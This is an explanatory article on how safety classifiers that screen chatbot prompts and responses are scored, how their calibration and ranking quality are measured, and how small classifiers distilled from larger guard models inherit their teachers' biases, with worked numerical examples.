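# Calibration and ranking quality in safety classifiers distilled from larger models

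## What does a safety classifier's score mean?

A safety classifier is a model that reads a user's prompt, a chatbot's response or both, and scores how likely the text is to be harmful under some policy. Companies run these classifiers alongside the large language models in their applications because those models' own training does not stop every dangerous request. The score usually lies between 0 and 1 and looks like a probability, but whether it behaves like one varies between classifiers. Many small classifiers are trained on the judgements of a larger model. Such a classifier can have good ranking quality, meaning that it reliably scores harmful text above harmless text, but poor calibration, meaning that its scores are far from the actual probabilities of harm. A classifier can also be well calibrated but rank poorly.

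### What goes in and what comes out

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompt classification, in which the classifier is given only what the user wrote, from response classification, in which it is given both the prompt and the answer. The prompt is included because an answer is hard to judge alone. For example, "Sure, here is the recipe" may refer to soup or explosives.

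A prompt check can stop a request before the main model responds, but it cannot catch harm that first appears in the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of an innocent question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route after several paragraphs. Its classifier therefore scores the response token by token (a word or piece of a word at a time), so the application can cut the answer off midway.

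A safety classifier often returns more than one number. OpenAI's moderation service returns an overall flag, a yes or no for each category of harm, such as harassment or self-harm, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. OpenAI describes the scores as the model's confidence, with higher values meaning more confidence, and advises developers to treat them as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. This description is enough to rank two texts by score, but not to determine how often a text with a score of 0.8 is harmful. OpenAI also warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration over time because it keeps upgrading the underlying model.

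### Two ways to produce a score

One way is to put a classification head on top of a language model. The body of the model turns the text into a list of numbers, x. The head multiplies each of them by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. The sum is the logit, z = w·x + b, which can take any value from very negative to very positive. A function called the sigmoid then squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

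score = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of 5 gives 0.993. The inverse, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), recovers the logit from a score p. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a formal study of such heads, uses this inverse to convert a cut-off on the score into a cut-off on the logit. The logit is also called the log-odds because it is the logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). For example, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so its logit is ln 4.

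The other way belongs to guard models, which are safety classifiers built from a language model that answers with a verdict word. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, describe this as the standard design. Before it writes a word, a language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. To get a score, Liu and colleagues take only the logits of the two verdict words and rescale them so that the two probabilities add up to one:

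score = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.06 and "safe" a probability of 0.02, and spreads the other 0.92 over words that are not verdicts. The score is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02), or 0.75. Because the rescaling discards the other 0.92, the score does not show that the model was unlikely to give a verdict.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(z_unsafe) gives σ(z_unsafe − z_safe), so a guard model's score is also the sigmoid of a logit, in this case the difference between the logits of its two verdict words. Both routes always produce a number between 0 and 1, but that number need not match any real-world frequency.

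Some guard models come with software that doesn't output the score. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) compared several guards but could not measure WildGuard's ranking quality, because WildGuard's library gave no probability of harm. Anyone with access to the model's logits can still compute that probability, as Liu and colleagues did for WildGuard.

### Why the classifier is usually a small model

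A classifier that screens traffic has to run on every request, and nearly all requests are harmless, so it mostly adds computation and delay to the requests of users who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the company's first generation of classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. A later design reduced the increase to about 1%, largely because a first stage that needs very little computation screens every request and passes on only those that seem suspicious.

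Open guard models have the same problem on a smaller scale. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) reports that current ones have between 1 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and take seconds per request on an ordinary processor.

Distillation is a common way to reduce the cost of running a classifier. A large model, the teacher, labels a collection of texts, and a smaller model, the student, trains to reproduce those labels. The teacher can supply a hard label, which is its yes-or-no verdict, or a soft label, which is the probability it assigns to "yes". The developer pays for the teacher during training and runs only the student afterwards.

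Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, an open guard model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, as the teacher to label roughly 97,000 prompts. This took almost eight hours on a small graphics processor, at 3.4 prompts per second. One of the students, with 66 million parameters, took about 24 milliseconds per prompt on a six-core desktop processor. At those speeds, a million prompts would take the teacher almost three and a half days and the student under seven hours, on cheaper hardware. Lee and colleagues distilled the same teacher into a model with 435 million parameters. That model took a quarter of the teacher's time per token, used 12% of its peak memory and cost 26% as much to run.

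Lee and colleagues evaluated their student model on its yes-or-no decisions and its ranking, and on average it did better than its teacher on both. Neither test depends on whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% probability.

### Calibration and ranking quality

A safety classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often prompts are harmful. For example, about 80% of the prompts that score near 0.8 should be harmful (adapted from *Probability calibration*, by the machine-learning library scikit-learn). Calibration is a property of groups of prompts. A single prompt is either harmful under the policy or not, so it can't show whether 0.8 was the right score for it.

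Ranking quality is how reliably a classifier gives harmful texts higher scores than harmless ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. A common measure is the AUROC, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

An invented example shows how much calibration and ranking quality can differ. Each of the six prompts below represents 1,000 similar prompts, and the second column gives the share that careful reviewers would label harmful. Classifiers A and B score all of the prompts.

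| Prompt | Share harmful | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" | 5% | 0.05 | 0.000008 |
| "How does lock picking work?" | 20% | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| "How do I find out where someone lives?" | 40% | 0.40 | 0.165 |
| "Write an email that looks like it comes from a bank" | 60% | 0.60 | 0.835 |
| "How do I read my partner's messages in secret?" | 80% | 0.80 | 0.996 |
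| "Write a program that steals saved passwords" | 95% | 0.95 | 0.999992 |

Classifier A is perfectly calibrated. Classifier B has the same logits as A, multiplied by four. This pushes its scores much of the way toward saturation, where almost all scores lie very near 0 or 1, and makes them wrong as probabilities in every row. For the prompts about a partner's messages, B's score implies that 996 in 1,000 are harmful, but the actual number is 800. For the prompts about finding someone's address, it implies 165 in 1,000, but the actual number is 400.

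Both classifiers still put the six rows in the same order and have the same ranking quality. If one harmful and one harmless prompt are drawn at random from the 6,000, the harmful one scores higher 86% of the time under both A and B (counting ties as half). *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) proves that applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the AUROC depends only on which text in each pair scores higher, and such a function preserves that order. A developer therefore cannot tell A from B by the AUROC alone.

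A model can also be badly calibrated without giving extreme scores. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that returns slightly less than 0.5 for every negative case and slightly more than 0.5 for every positive one. The model separates the two groups perfectly, but its scores, read as probabilities, give every case about a 50% chance of being positive.

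A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking. In the example, 3,000 of the 6,000 prompts are harmful, so a classifier that ignores the text and always returns 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. It can't rank the prompts, because they all get the same score. Petersen and colleagues make the same point about any model that always returns the base rate, the share of positive cases in the population, and they call calibration and the ability to separate cases "fully orthogonal properties". Good calibration is therefore no evidence that a classifier can find harmful text, and it is useful only if the classifier also ranks well, as A does.

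### From scores to decisions

Most applications need a yes-or-no decision, so they set a threshold, the score above which the classifier's output triggers an action such as blocking the request. With a threshold of 0.5, classifiers A and B flag the same three groups of prompts. With a threshold of 0.9, A flags only the password stealers, while B also flags the prompts about a partner's messages, a fifth of which are harmless. B's operator would have to raise the threshold to about 0.99985 to reproduce A's decisions. Poor calibration has not removed any information in this case, but it has changed what a score of 0.9 means.

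Four further terms describe what a threshold does to a given stream of text:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.
- The base rate is the share of harmful items in the traffic or test set.

Raising the threshold either lowers recall and the false positive rate or leaves them unchanged. Precision usually rises, though not at every step. Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, which the classifier's operator does not control.

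The remaining examples use an imaginary stream of 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 are harmless, so the base rate is 0.1%. This round number keeps the arithmetic easy. The true rate will differ by service and by type of harm, but harmful traffic is often scarce. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, for instance, calls mental health conversations that trigger safety concerns "extremely rare".

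A classifier's precision can be much lower when few prompts are harmful. The smallest student language model that da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained has half a billion parameters. It flagged 4,078 of the 5,761 harmful prompts in their benchmark and 23 of the 600 harmless ones, which gives a recall of 70.8%, a false positive rate of 3.8% and a precision of 99.4%. If recall and the false positive rate stayed the same on the imaginary traffic, the student would flag 708 harmful prompts and about 38,300 harmless ones, and its precision would be 1.8%.

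The real figure would probably be better, because the harmless prompts in the benchmark were weighted towards ones that look dangerous, and everyday prompts should cause fewer false alarms. But even at a tenth of the false positive rate, more than four out of five flags would be wrong. The 99.4% reflects a test set in which nine out of ten prompts are harmful.

How much those false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. A classifier can serve as a detector, whose output decides whether to block or allow, or as a recall gate, which runs before generation or before a more resource-intensive check and should miss very little, even if it raises many false alarms. The first classifier in Anthropic's two-stage design is a gate, and its false alarms are acceptable because a flagged exchange goes to a stronger classifier instead of being refused.

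## How are ranking and calibration measured, and what do the measures miss?

Ranking quality and calibration each have several measures, and two measures of the same quality can disagree about which classifier is better. An invented test set of 20 prompts, half of them harmful, is small enough to put through all of them by hand. The classifier gives these prompts only four different scores:

| Score | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Share harmful |
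|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 4 | 20% |

The order is sensible because higher scores always go with a larger share of harmful prompts, but the scores are too extreme in every row.

### AUROC

Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 raises recall and the false positive rate together. A plot of recall against the false positive rate is known as the ROC curve, and the AUROC is the area under it. For a random harmful and a random harmless prompt, with ties counting as half, it equals

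AUROC = P(harmful score > harmless score) + ½ × P(harmful score = harmless score)

The 20 prompts form 100 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. Each of the four harmful prompts at 0.99 outscores nine harmless ones and ties with the tenth. A tie counts as half a win, so these four prompts have 9.5 wins each, or 38 in total. The other three rows add 24, 11 and 2 wins. The total is 75 out of 100, so the AUROC is 0.75. A classifier that scores at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

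The AUROC does not depend on the base rate. If the test set contained ten times as many harmless prompts with the same distribution of scores, the AUROC would still be 0.75.

### Precision and the base rate

Precision does depend on the base rate. If π is the base rate,

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π))

A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% has a precision of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01), or 98.9%, on a test set that is half harmful. In hypothetical traffic of one million prompts, of which 0.1% are harmful, the same classifier flags 900 harmful prompts and 9,990 harmless ones, so its precision is 8.3%. For half of those flags to be correct at the same recall, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

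The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so it moves with the base rate too. Average precision is a common way to compute it. Going down the list of distinct scores, it multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that point and adds up the results:

average precision = Σ (recall at this score − recall at the previous score) × precision at this score

For the 20 prompts, average precision is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.70. With ten times as many harmless prompts, it would be 0.21, although the classifier ranks exactly as well as before.

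Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) point out in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a random classifier's AUPRC equals the base rate. In the benchmark da Cruz Filho and colleagues used for their distilled students, 91% of prompts are harmful, so an AUPRC of 0.95 would be only a little better than chance. The same score would be extraordinary on traffic with a base rate of 0.1%.

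Subtracting the base rate from the AUPRC, or dividing by it, does not remove the base rate's effect. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) tests both corrections, and a rescaling, on simulated classifiers. None of them works, because the effect of the base rate depends on the shape of each classifier's curve. An AUPRC is therefore useful for comparing classifiers on one dataset, but not for comparing one dataset with another. An average AUPRC over several benchmarks also depends on their base rates.

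### The dispute over AUPRC and AUROC

Many researchers believe that AUPRC is a better measure than AUROC when positive items are rare, as harmful prompts usually are. An influential source for this view is *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006). Davis and Goadrich observed that when negatives vastly outnumber positives, a large increase in false positives barely changes the false positive rate but greatly lowers precision. They constructed two rankings of 20 positive and 2,000 negative items. The first had a higher AUROC than the second (0.875 against 0.813) but a much lower AUPRC (0.038 against 0.514). The second ranking placed more than half of the positives close to the top.

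Davis and Goadrich also proved that if one classifier's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, the same holds for their precision-recall curves, and vice versa. The areas under the two kinds of curve can therefore rank the classifiers differently only when the classifiers' curves cross.

Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two classifiers that both had an AUROC of 0.8, but one was much better among the highest-scoring items. The other needed a false positive rate of 16% to reach a recall of 50%. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, that meant 160 false positives and a precision of about 75%. With 10,000 negatives instead, it meant 1,600 false positives and a precision of about 25%, but the ROC curve looked the same. They concluded that precision-recall plots are more informative for imbalanced data.

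McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim. They rewrite both areas as averages over thresholds t, where each t is the score of a randomly chosen positive item:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all items scoring above t]

Here FPR(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t. The main difference between the formulas is that the AUPRC formula divides FPR(t) by the share of items scoring above t. Few items score above a high threshold, so false positives there count for much more in the AUPRC.

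Suppose a classifier scores six prompts whose true labels, from the highest score to the lowest, are harmless, harmful, harmful, harmless, harmless, harmful. Swapping the top two prompts corrects one mistake and raises the AUROC from 0.44 to 0.56, and so does swapping the bottom two. Average precision rises from 0.56 to 0.72 after the swap at the top, but only to 0.59 after the swap at the bottom.

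On this account, the choice between AUROC and AUPRC depends on which mistakes do more harm, not on how rare the positives are. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, and for screening tasks in which a miss does much more harm than a false positive. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are very harmful and only the top-ranked items lead to action. They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPRC is better under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

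They also warn that selecting by AUPRC can favor groups with higher base rates. If positives are rare enough in one group, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be in the other group. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing among random changes by AUPRC improved the ranking within the 5% group and worsened it within the 1% group. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar base rates and clearer where the rates differed more. A safety team that selects models by overall AUPRC could likewise get improvements mainly on the kinds of traffic where harm is most common.

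Both sides of the dispute over AUROC and AUPRC accept the mathematics, and each has a valid point. AUROC gives most of its weight to false positive rates too high for any service to accept in a classifier that blocks requests. AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking, but it averages precision at the test set's base rate. At least half the examples in many safety benchmarks are harmful, so AUPRC on those benchmarks is a poor guide to how many false alarms a service would see. Richardson and colleagues suggest focusing on the top of the ranking by computing AUROC only up to a chosen false positive rate. With a limit of 10%, this partial AUROC distinguished between simulated classifiers like those of Saito and Rehmsmeier, and it stayed the same at every base rate.

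### Tied scores and AUPRC software

A classifier's AUPRC can also depend on the software that computes it. When several items have the same score, no threshold can separate them, so the precision-recall curve has a gap that the software must fill. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, examined ten popular tools and found that they use several methods. Some draw a straight line across the gap, others draw the curve expected if the tied items were randomly ordered, and those that compute average precision use steps.

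For the 20 prompts, the AUPRC is 0.70 with steps, 0.72 with the random-order curve, and 0.77 with straight lines that start from a precision of 1 at a recall of 0. The straight lines overestimate it because precision usually drops quickly at first and then levels off, so the true curve runs below them. In an extreme case from Davis and Goadrich, a straight line gives an AUPRC of 0.50, while the correct curve gives 0.031.

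The tools can also differ widely on real data. Chen and colleagues ran the ten tools on a blood cell classifier that returns only yes or no, so its items fall into two tied groups. The tools returned six different values, from 0.416 to 0.684. In data from a contest to predict complications of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams ranked first under some tools and settings and last under others. The scikit-learn library offers both average precision and the straight-line method, so naming the library does not identify the method used.

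Safety classifiers are prone to this problem with tied scores because scores very close to 0 or 1 often become identical when software rounds them. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to avoid joining points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines, to state the tool, version and method they used, and to report results from more than one method where they can. Ties affect the AUROC much less, and most of the tools agreed on its value.

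### Recall at a low false positive rate

A more direct measure is recall at a false positive rate the service can tolerate. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the recall when the threshold is just strict enough to keep the false positive rate at or below a limit, such as 1%. For the 20 prompts and a limit of 10%, the threshold must lie between 0.85 and 0.99, and the recall is 40%.

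This measure can show large differences between classifiers with similar AUROC. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, built detectors that use the internal activations of 12 small language models. Each detector projects the activations onto a single direction, fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. With one way of fitting the direction, the mean AUROC was 0.982 and the mean recall at a false positive rate of 1% was 0.797. With another, the figures were 0.975 and 0.706. AUROC differed by 0.007, while recall differed by 0.091. On the imaginary traffic, the second method would miss 91 more of every 1,000 harmful prompts for the same number of false alarms.

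A change that tends to improve accuracy can lower recall at a low false positive rate. Chegini and colleagues found that letting a language model reason before its verdict tended to improve accuracy, but in a safety classifier they had fine-tuned, reasoning cut recall at a 1% false positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%.

Recall at a single false positive rate depends on very few harmless prompts. The benchmark of da Cruz Filho and colleagues contains 600 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit allows six false alarms, and one unusual prompt can shift the threshold noticeably. A 0.1% limit would allow no false alarms. Tied scores also affect the result. In the 20-prompt example, they make the false positive rate jump from 10% to 30%, so recall at a 20% limit is still the 40% reached at 10%. Llorente-Saguer instead interpolates along the ROC curve, which would give 55% here, but an operator could reach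 that recall only by flagging some of the tied prompts at random.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, propose a compromise. They work on cheap classifiers for Anthropic's models and considered ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false positive rates, and recall at a single rate too noisy. Their log-space AUROC is the area under the ROC curve when the false positive rate runs from 0.001 to 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. If the area is divided by the width of that range, so that a perfect classifier gets 1, the formula is

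log-space AUROC = (1 / ln 100) × ∫ recall d(ln FPR), from FPR = 0.001 to FPR = 0.1

False positive rates from 0.001 to 0.01 make up half of this scale, but less than 1% of the range in the ordinary AUROC. Like the AUROC, the measure doesn't depend on the base rate, but the two can't be compared directly because a random classifier would score about 0.02 on this measure instead of 0.5. The measure also excludes false positive rates above 0.1, which may matter for a recall gate.

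Like the AUROC, the other ranking measures depend only on the order of the scores, so they cannot detect poor calibration either.

### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of calibration is the ECE. It starts from the classifier's confidence in its own verdict, which is the score s if the verdict is "harmful" and 1 − s if it is "harmless". The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy:

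ECE = Σ (number of predictions in the bin / total) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

In the example, confidence is 0.99 on ten prompts and 80% of those verdicts are correct, a gap of 0.19. On the prompts that score 0.85, only 60% of the verdicts are correct, a gap of 0.25. On the prompts that score 0.25, confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is again 60%, a gap of 0.15. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.195.

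Another version of ECE bins the scores and compares the average score in each bin with the share of harmful items. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) uses this version with squared gaps. The two versions can give different results. Suppose half of the prompts score 0.95, of which 90% are harmful, and half score 0.05, of which none are. Every score is five percentage points too high, but the ECE based on confidence is zero because every verdict has a confidence of 0.95 and 95% of the verdicts are correct. Binning the scores directly gives an ECE of 0.05.

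*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) divides the error from binning into binning bias and statistical bias. Binning bias makes the ECE too low because opposite errors within a bin cancel. If half of a bin's prompts score 0.82 and are harmful 92% of the time, and the other half score 0.88 and are harmful 78% of the time, the average score and the fraction of harmful prompts are both 0.85, so the bin shows no gap.

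Statistical bias comes from having too few items and often makes the ECE too high. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives ten prompts a score of 0.8, the chance that exactly eight of them are harmful is only about 30%. The expected gap between the score and the harmful fraction is about 0.10, and with 1,000 prompts it is still about 0.01. Using more bins reduces the cancellation within each bin but leaves fewer items in it. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* reports that no estimator of the true squared error is consistent without assumptions about the data.

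In practice, the choice of bins may have little effect on ECE. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. For six general-purpose models, Hu computed ECE with equal-width bins and again with bins holding equal numbers of items. The two results never differed by more than 0.003, while the models' ECEs ranged from 0.126 to 0.368. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between classifiers are less reliable, especially on small test sets.

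### Brier score and negative log-likelihood

Two other measures need no bins. With y = 1 for a harmful item and y = 0 for a harmless one, and N items in total,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (s − y)²

negative log-likelihood = −(1/N) × Σ [y × ln s + (1 − y) × ln(1 − s)]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood. They differ most in how they penalize confident errors. A harmful prompt with a score of 0.01 adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the negative log-likelihood sum. With a score of one in a million, it adds almost 1, the maximum, to the Brier sum and 13.8 to the negative log-likelihood sum. A score of exactly 0 makes the negative log-likelihood infinite, so software usually limits how extreme a score can be. If a classifier's scores are mostly near 0 or 1, a handful of errors and the choice of that limit can determine its negative log-likelihood.

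The example classifier has a Brier score of 0.239 and a negative log-likelihood of 0.860. A classifier that ignores the text and always returns 0.5 would get 0.25 and 0.693. The example classifier is therefore slightly better than this baseline by Brier score but clearly worse by negative log-likelihood.

Lek and colleagues use both as measures of calibration, but both also depend on how well the classifier separates harmful from harmless text. The Brier score can be split to show this. Take all the items with the same score s, and let f be the share of them that are harmful. Their average squared error is (s − f)² + f(1 − f). Averaged over all items, the term f(1 − f) equals π(1 − π) minus the average of (f − π)². Hence

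Brier score = average of (s − f)² − average of (f − π)² + π(1 − π)

The three terms of the Brier score are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures calibration, and despite its name, a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the positive rate in each of the classifier's groups differs from the base rate, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. It doesn't depend on the scores assigned to the groups, so a classifier that ranked everything backwards would have the same resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the test set.

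In the example, reliability is 0.0393, resolution is 0.05 and uncertainty is 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.0393 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.2393. Perfect calibration would remove only the first term and lower the score to 0.20. A lower Brier score can come from better calibration, better separation or an easier test set. On the imaginary traffic, uncertainty is only 0.001, so a classifier that returns 0.001 for every prompt has a Brier score of 0.001. The split is exact when items are grouped by identical scores. If most scores are different, the evaluator has to group them into bins, and the split becomes approximate.

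### Rare harmful prompts and confident errors

An ECE that pools all items can hide serious failures when harm is rare. Harmful prompts make up only 0.1% of the imaginary traffic, so errors on them barely change the average. A classifier that scores every prompt 0 misses all 1,000 harmful prompts, but its ECE is only 0.001 because its confidence is 100% and its accuracy is 99.9%. If it scored every prompt 0.001 instead, its ECE would be zero.

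Class-conditional ECE applies the same formula to the harmful and harmless items separately. It can reveal errors that pooled ECE hides, even in Hu's benchmark, where half of the items are harmful. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest pooled ECE of the five models in the main ranking, at 0.127, but it missed 54% of the harmful items. Its ECE was 0.310 on the harmful items and 0.063 on the harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B instead flagged 85% of the harmless items, and its ECE was 0.730 on those items and 0.030 on the harmful ones.

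A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still have a high class-conditional ECE. For example, the classifier that always returns 0.001 has a confidence of 0.999 on harmful prompts and an accuracy of zero, so its ECE for that class is 0.999. Class-conditional ECE is better for showing which class the classifier gets confidently wrong than for testing calibration.

Lek and colleagues count such mistakes directly with an overconfident error rate, the share of all items that a model gets wrong with confidence above 90%. In the 20-prompt example there are two, a harmless prompt at 0.99 and a harmful one at 0.01, so the rate is 10%. This rate has the same weakness as pooled ECE when harm is rare, but it is easy to split by class. In the example, one in ten harmful prompts scores below 0.1, and one in ten harmless prompts scores above 0.9. Neither share depends on the base rate, and any threshold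 above 0.1 will miss the harmful prompts counted in the first.

The next table gives every measure for the 20 prompts, first with the original scores and then with each score replaced by the share of harmful prompts in its row.

| Measure | Original scores | Replaced scores |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUPRC (average precision) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 10% | 40% | 40% |
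| ECE, all prompts | 0.195 | 0 |
| ECE, harmful prompts | 0.29 | 0 |
| ECE, harmless prompts | 0.34 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.239 | 0.200 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.860 | 0.587 |
| Errors with confidence above 90% | 10% | 0% |

Log-space AUROC is missing because ten harmless prompts are too few to measure a false positive rate below 10%. The zeros in the last column are unrealistically low because the replacement scores are tested on the same 20 prompts they came from. On new prompts, the shares would differ and some calibration error would return.

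## What does a student learn from a larger teacher's labels?

A student learns about harm mostly from its teacher's judgements rather than from ground-truth labels. The meaning of its scores depends on the form of those judgements and on how training weights them.

### The distillation loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed the usual training objective, which has two parts. One compares the student's output with the teacher's, and the other compares it with the true label. Both parts use cross-entropy, which is the negative log-likelihood of the previous section except that the target t can be any probability, not only 0 or 1. For one text with a student score of q,

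H(t, q) = −[t × ln q + (1 − t) × ln(1 − q)]

The part of the loss that involves the teacher also has a temperature, T, which divides both models' logits before the sigmoid turns them into scores. Two texts with teacher scores of 0.98 and 0.999 look almost the same, but their logits are 3.9 and 6.9. At T = 4 the scores become 0.73 and 0.85, so the difference between the texts has more influence on the student.

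For a yes-or-no classifier, a common version of the whole loss is

loss = (1 − λ) × T² × H(p_T, q_T) + λ × H(y, q)

Here p_T and q_T are the teacher's and student's scores at temperature T, y is the true label, and λ is the weight of the true labels, between 0 and 1. The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels than on the teacher's. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

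Many papers use a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, for the first part. This divergence differs from the cross-entropy only by an amount that does not depend on the student, so the same student minimizes both.

### The best score under each kind of label

A small student cannot tell apart all the prompts that a larger model or a human reviewer can. Suppose that 1,000 prompts look alike to it, so it gives them all the same score q. If their average target is t, their average loss is H(t, q), and the slope of this loss with respect to q is

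(q − t) / (q × (1 − q))

The slope is zero only when q = t, so the best student outputs the average of the labels it trained on, whatever those labels are.

Now suppose that 400 of the 1,000 prompts are truly harmful and the teacher gives all 1,000 a score of 0.7. The table shows the best student's score for five kinds of training label, all at a temperature of 1.

| Training labels for the 1,000 prompts | Best student's score |
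|---|---|
| True labels: 400 harmful, 600 harmless | 0.40 |
| Soft labels: 0.7 for every prompt | 0.70 |
| Hard labels with a threshold of 0.5: all 1,000 harmful | 1.00 |
| Verdicts sampled from the teacher: about 700 harmful, 300 harmless | about 0.70 |
| Soft labels and true labels with equal weight (λ = 0.5) | 0.55 |

Hard labels harm calibration most because the threshold turns the teacher's 70% judgement into a label of 1. No finite logit gives a score of exactly 1, so training keeps pushing the student's logit up. This is one cause of the saturated scores explained in the next section.

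Sampled verdicts are also yes-or-no labels, but they avoid this problem. Each prompt has a 70% chance of being labeled "harmful", so the mix of labels across the group reflects the teacher's uncertainty. Sampling adds some noise, but with 1,000 prompts, the share labeled harmful will usually fall within three percentage points of 70%.

A developer who saves only a guard model's verdict word may not notice whether the training set contains hard labels or sampled verdicts. If the software always picks the likelier word, the labels are hard, with a threshold of 0.5. If it draws the word at random according to the model's probabilities, they are sampled verdicts.

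Hard labels do not always make a student's scores more extreme. Suppose the student cannot distinguish between 1,000 prompts, but the teacher gives 600 of them a score of 0.9 and the other 400 a score of 0.4. Soft labels train the student to score every prompt 0.7, the teacher's average. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first 600 prompts are labeled harmful, so hard labels train the student to score every prompt 0.6, which is closer to 0.5 and therefore less extreme.

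With soft labels or sampled verdicts, the student in the example is calibrated to its teacher, not to the truth. Of the prompts it scores 0.7, the teacher would call 70% harmful, but only 40% are. An evaluator testing against sampled teacher verdicts would find almost no calibration error in this group, although the actual gap is 0.3. With hard teacher labels for both training and testing, the student would score these prompts 1 and appear perfectly calibrated, but the actual gap would be 0.6.

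Training at a temperature above 1 can stop the student's scores from matching the teacher's on average. Suppose the student cannot distinguish two prompts that the teacher scores 0.98 and 0.50. At T = 1, the best student gives both the average, 0.74. At T = 4, it learns the average of the softened scores, 0.73 and 0.50, which becomes 0.86 when the temperature is set back to 1. As the training temperature rises further, the student's score approaches the one given by the average of the teacher's logits. This does not matter if the student can reproduce each teacher score separately, but a much smaller model often cannot.

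The labels also limit what the student can learn about ranking. Suppose a second group of prompts is 55% harmful and the teacher scores it 0.6. The teacher scores the first group higher, though only 40% of it is harmful, and a student trained on soft labels learns the same wrong order. Hard labels are 1 for both groups, so they contain no information about which should rank higher. In practice, a student trained on hard labels still ranks prompts to some extent, because a prompt that resembles many harmless examples gets a lower score than one that resembles none.

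### Giving harmful examples more weight

Harmful examples are often scarce in training data, so developers commonly multiply their part of the loss by a weight, w. If a share p of a group of look-alike texts carries the label "harmful", the average loss becomes

−[w × p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

Setting the slope to zero gives the best score:

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 12, a group in which 10% of texts are harmful scores 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.9), or 0.57. A group with 1% harmful texts scores 0.11, and one with 40% scores 0.89. The formula multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by w, so it adds ln w to every logit, which is about 2.5 for w = 12.

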